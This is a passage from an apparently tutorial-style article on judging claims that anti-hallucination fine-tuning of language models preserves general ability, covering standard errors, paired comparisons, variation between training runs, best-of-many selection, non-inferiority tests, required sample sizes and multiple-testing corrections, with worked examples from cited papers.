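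*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) similarly plots performance on the new task against general performance, for two models and three tasks. Its method stayed near the frontier throughout. It also kept more general performance than a cautious version of SFT that had learned the task about equally well, which is stronger evidence than beating an aggressive version would have been.

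For anti-hallucination training, the best quantity to match depends on the question:

- **Equal hallucination rate** shows which method costs less for the same benefit. Binary RAR and VeriScore happened to end with nearly equal rates on varied subjects, and Binary RAR's general average was 2.6 points higher.
- **Equal coverage** shows whether a model has become better at choosing which questions to answer or has only become more cautious. R-Tuning and TruthRL declined a similar share of questions, but TruthRL gave far more correct answers.
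- **Equal drift** shows whether a method does less damage than others that change the model just as much. The change should be in the model's predictions, as KL divergence measures it. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved, using several measures, and saw no clear difference between runs that forgot badly and runs that did not.

### A reporting checklist

A claim that fine-tuning reduced hallucination without harming other abilities is much easier to judge if the paper gives:

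- hallucination and general scores for the original model, the plain fine-tune and the treated model, with both scores from the same checkpoint
- every difference between the plain and treated runs, including loss terms, removed data and training steps
- the number and range of settings tried for each method, and the tests used to choose among them or to stop training
- the prompt format, decoding settings and judge, and whether the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data
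- the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, with forced-answer accuracy
- each general benchmark separately, with starting values, so that readers can work out both point changes and relative ones
- results at several strengths of the intervention, compared at equal hallucination rates

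## Telling a small loss from chance

Even with a matched baseline, two scores can differ by chance. A benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions, and a second training run with the same settings would produce a slightly different model. Many of the changes reported after anti-hallucination training are only one to three points, which chance could often explain.

### The standard error of a score

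The standard error of a score is how far it would typically move if the benchmark had used a different set of similar questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. Extending 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score gives a 95% interval, which will contain the true score about 95% of the time.

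| Test | Questions | Value of one question | Example score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.61 points | 83.5% (original Qwen3-8B) | 2.9 | 77.8–89.2 |
| IFEval | 541 | 0.18 points | 37.5% (Gemma-3-1B, plain fine-tune) | 2.1 | 33.4–41.6 |
| NoiseFiT's hallucination test | 208 | 0.48 points | 77.2% (Mistral-7B, plain fine-tune) | 2.9 | 71.5–82.9 |

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both contain error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score rose from 83.5 to 86.1 after training with Binary RAR. With one answer per problem, this 2.6-point difference has a standard error of about 4.0, so it could easily be due to chance.

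### Repeated answers to one question

The last row of the table assumes one answer per question, but Khadangi and colleagues collected five. A model that has learned something false will tend to repeat the mistake, so a second answer to the same question adds less information than a new question would. Treating the 1,040 answers as separate questions would therefore understate the standard error, making it less than half as large as it would be with one answer per question.

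Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first and then calculating the standard error from those averages. With *K* answers per question, it is

√((*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*)

where *V* measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, and *W* how much its answers vary on the same question. Extra answers reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives *V* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6. Five answers per question then reduce the standard error by 32%, whereas treating them as independent would suggest a reduction of 55%.

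Mistral's best noisy run scored 78.4 on the hallucination test, 1.2 points higher than the plain fine-tune. For two separate samples, the standard error of this difference is between 1.8 points (if all the answers were independent) and 4.1 points (with one answer per question), so the gain is less than one standard error.

There is little evidence behind the gain. The category scores work out to 815 correct answers for the noisy model and 803 for the plain one. All 12 extra correct answers come from the 15 questions about famous sports players, and the gains and losses in the other 16 categories cancel out.

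Answers are also not independent when a benchmark contains groups of related questions. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) asks each question in six wordings and treats the six as one unit. It also compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which shows how large a difference noise alone can produce.

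### Comparing models on the same questions

If two models answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores, so much of the error cancels when we subtract one from the other. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference on each question before averaging. If exactly one of the models is right on a share *d* of the questions, and their scores differ by *Δ*, the standard error of the difference is

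√((*d* − *Δ*²) / *n*)

Suppose two models each score 50% on the same 1,000 questions. If their successes are unrelated, one model will be right and the other wrong on about half of the questions, and the standard error of the difference between their scores will be 2.2 percentage points. If this happens on only 10% of the questions, the standard error will be 1.0 point.

For small samples, researchers can use the exact McNemar test, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) does. The test uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and it gives the probability that coin flips would split them at least as unevenly. For example, suppose a fine-tuned model fails ten HumanEval problems that the original model solved and solves four that the original failed. Its score falls by 3.7 percentage points, but coin flips would give a split at least this uneven 18% of the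 time, so the fall is weak evidence of harm.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) estimated how much pairing helps on HumanEval for models that score about 50%. Averaging here means taking the mean over many answers to each problem.

| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
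| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Papers often publish only total scores, which do not show how often the models disagreed. Wang offers a rule of thumb for this case, based on comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers each question once, the paired standard error of the difference between two scores is usually close to the ordinary standard error of a single score. Models fine-tuned from the same original may be more alike than Wang's typical pair, which would make the paired standard error smaller.

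Gemma scored 37.52 on IFEval (203 of 541 prompts) after the plain fine-tune and 29.21 (158 prompts) in the run with the most accurate answers, a loss of 8.3 points. An unpaired calculation gives a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% interval for the loss of 2.7 to 13.9 points. Wang's rule gives a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval of 4.2 to 12.4 points. By either method, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the loss.

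### Variation between training runs

This result concerns two particular models, so we can't tell from it whether random variation in training would cause the same loss if Khadangi and colleagues trained both again. Random numbers determine the order of the training examples and the starting values of a low-rank adapter, so a different random seed produces a different model.

An unlucky training run may explain why the plain Qwen3-8B fine-tune of Xu and colleagues did so badly on IFEval. It scored about five standard errors below the two rival methods, even without pairing the scores by prompt, so the choice of prompts almost certainly doesn't explain the gap.

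In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and compared data and training recipes. Late in the project, they repeated one run with two other seeds. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

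Other fine-tunes have varied less:

- In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), the standard deviation over three LoRA runs was 0.3 to 0.8 points for one baseline on MMLU, GSM8K and MBPP.
- *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.1 points for one method and 1.6 for another on the same trivia questions.
- In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where coding agents managed the training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, most standard deviations were between one and three points, but one on code reached 6.9.

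Safety scores can vary too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs of the same fine-tune of a small Llama model had harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. All five were more harmful than the original model, so fine-tuning clearly increased harmfulness, though by an uncertain amount.

With only a few runs, the estimated standard deviation is very uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation. Seed variation can also be smaller than the error from sampling questions. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than expected by chance, but fewer did on HellaSwag.

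To compare two methods rather than two models, we need to include both kinds of variation. If each method has *R* training runs and the standard deviation between runs is *s*, the standard error is approximately

√(question error² + 2*s*²/*R*)

Adding questions reduces only the first part. For Gemma's loss on IFEval, the question error is about 2.1 points and *R* is 1, so the loss is significant only if *s* is below about 2.6 points. The measured values of *s* above fall on both sides of that limit. So there is strong evidence that this noisy model follows instructions less well, but much weaker evidence that its noise setting causes such losses.

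Kirouane and Petrocheilos also work out how many runs a comparison needs. For a two-sided 5% test with a 90% chance of detecting a true difference *D*, each method needs about

2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × *s* / *D*)²

runs. With their standard deviation of 4.4, this is about 11 runs per method for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2. If *s* were 1 point, six runs per method would be enough to detect a difference of two points.

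### Choosing the best of many settings

If researchers try many settings and report the best, its score will probably be partly luck. If 20 settings have no effect and their scores vary independently with the same standard error, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true score. With a standard error of two points, the best setting would appear to gain nearly four points. The average excess is about 1.2 standard errors with five settings and 2.5 with a hundred.

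Khadangi and colleagues tried 20 noise settings on Mistral and report a best IFEval score of 14.42, compared with 11.46 for the plain fine-tune. The 20 noisy runs averaged 12.7, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If all 20 settings were equally good, we would expect the best run to be about 2.3 points above this average by chance alone, but it was only 1.8 above. So the results give no reason to think the top-scoring setting is better than the others.

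The hallucination scores lead to the same conclusion. The 13 noisy Mistral runs that were scored average 76.2, with a standard deviation of 1.2. If all 13 settings were equally good, we would expect the best to score about 78.2 by chance, and the actual best scored 78.4. The apparent benefit for Mistral therefore depends entirely on selecting the highest-scoring run.

The paper's significance tests don't show whether a small loss from adding noise is due to chance, because they compare each noisy model with the original model instead of the plain fine-tune. All 13 noisy Mistral runs differ significantly from the original, including the ten that scored below the plain fine-tune. Fine-tuning without noise had already raised Mistral's score, so these results could come from the fine-tuning alone. The paper also uses the Epps-Singleton test, which detects any kind of difference between two distributions,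 so a significant result need not mean an improvement. The text describes every comparison as significant, but one of the four for Gemma was not (*p* = 0.105).

For a fair test, researchers should choose the setting on one set of questions and measure its performance on another. They should also retrain the model at that setting with new random seeds, since the result may partly reflect luck in the training run.

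### "No significant drop" and "no drop"

A significance test checks whether a score difference at least as large as the one observed would be unlikely if there were no true difference. A benchmark with few questions often cannot rule out chance even when the loss is real, so "no significant drop" may only mean that the benchmark was too small.

Binary RAR lowered Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 87.2 to 85.2. The standard error of this difference is about 1.4 points by Wang's rule, so the drop is not statistically significant. But the data are compatible with a loss of four points, which some users would care about.

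To support a claim of "no degradation", researchers can use a non-inferiority test, which tries to rule out any loss large enough to matter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a short recipe for such tests, which for a benchmark score works like this:

1. Before seeing the results, decide on the largest acceptable loss, called the margin.
2. Measure the loss and its standard error, preferably by a paired comparison.
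3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss. For a one-sided 5% test, this gives the largest loss that the data do not exclude.
4. Claim non-inferiority only if this figure is below the margin.

For Binary RAR on IFEval, the data are consistent with a loss of up to about 4.4 points (2.0 + 1.645 × 1.4, calculated from unrounded figures). On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, the score rose from 92.8 to 93.4 with a standard error of about 0.7, so the data rule out a loss of more than about 0.6 points. With a one-point margin, this model would pass on GSM8K and fail on IFEval.

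The choice of margin can therefore decide the result. If the margin is Chen, Asai and colleagues' 10% stopping limit, which is 8.7 points on IFEval, the model passes easily. A margin should reflect how large a loss users would accept, and setting it after seeing the results makes it easy to pick one that the model passes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one, so readers can compare it with their own.

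A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), four of twelve models had significantly different scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the study's ten-point margin.

Few authors set a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with the per-question answers a reader would need to run a paired test.

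### How many questions a test needs

Suppose fine-tuning causes no loss, and we want an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with margin *m*. By chance, the measured loss will be more than 0.842 standard errors above zero 20% of the time. The test adds another 1.645 standard errors, so the margin must be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors wide. With no true difference, the paired standard error is √(*d*/*n*), which gives

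*n* = 2.487² × *d* / *m*²

If 10% of the answers change between correct and wrong and the margin is one percentage point, *n* = 6.183 × 0.10 / 0.01², or about 6,200 questions. The table gives approximate numbers for other cases.

| Answers that change | One-point margin | Two-point margin | Three-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 770 | 340 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 1,550 | 690 |
| 20% | 12,400 | 3,100 | 1,370 |

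Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions the test needs. A small true loss also raises that number. If the model really loses half a point, only half of the one-point margin is left, and the test needs about 25,000 questions.

If 10% of answers change, IFEval's 541 prompts are enough to rule out a loss of more than about 3.4 points, and HumanEval's 164 problems are enough to rule out one of more than about 6.1. With one answer per question, either benchmark is very unlikely to show that a model lost less than a point.

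It is realistic for 10% of answers to change. Singh compared compressed models with their originals and found that a median of 12% of answers changed across all benchmarks, with 14% on MMLU and 7.7% on GSM8K. In a comparison of two compression methods on 1,000 GSM8K questions, the scores differed by 0.58 points, but 9.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. Testing for a two-point margin would have needed 2,730 questions.

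Singh applies the same formula to equivalence tests, which must rule out a large gain as well as a large loss. With the number of questions the formula gives, an equivalence test has only about a 60% chance of passing when there is no true difference. Raising that chance to 80% in the main example would take about 8,600 questions instead of 6,200.

These figures are for comparing two particular models. To claim that a training method lowers scores by less than a point, researchers also need repeated training runs. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, they need about 13 runs of each method, even with unlimited questions.

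### Testing many benchmarks at once

The more benchmarks researchers use, the more likely it is that at least one will show a significant loss by chance. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no true effects, the probability is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with ten tests each *p*-value must be 0.5% or lower. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

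Khadangi and colleagues tested 36 noisy models on six benchmarks, which makes 216 comparisons with the plain fine-tunes. About 11 of these should be significant at the 5% level even if the noise has no effect. Gemma's loss on IFEval is one of the largest changes, so it should also meet the stricter standard, a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0002 for 216 tests. The unpaired calculation gives a *p*-value of 0.004, which is above the threshold, while Wang's rule for paired comparisons gives about 0.00006, which is below it. Results for each prompt would show which *p*-value is closer to the truth.

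Claiming that none of ten benchmarks fell by more than the margin requires no correction for multiple tests. The model has to pass all ten non-inferiority tests, so a false claim would require it to pass the test on a benchmark where its true loss exceeds the margin, which happens at most 5% of the time.

But a harmless method will often fail at least one of the ten tests. If it has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is only 11%. If 10% of answers change, raising that chance to 80% would take about 13,400 questions per benchmark with a one-point margin, or about 1,500 with a three-point margin.
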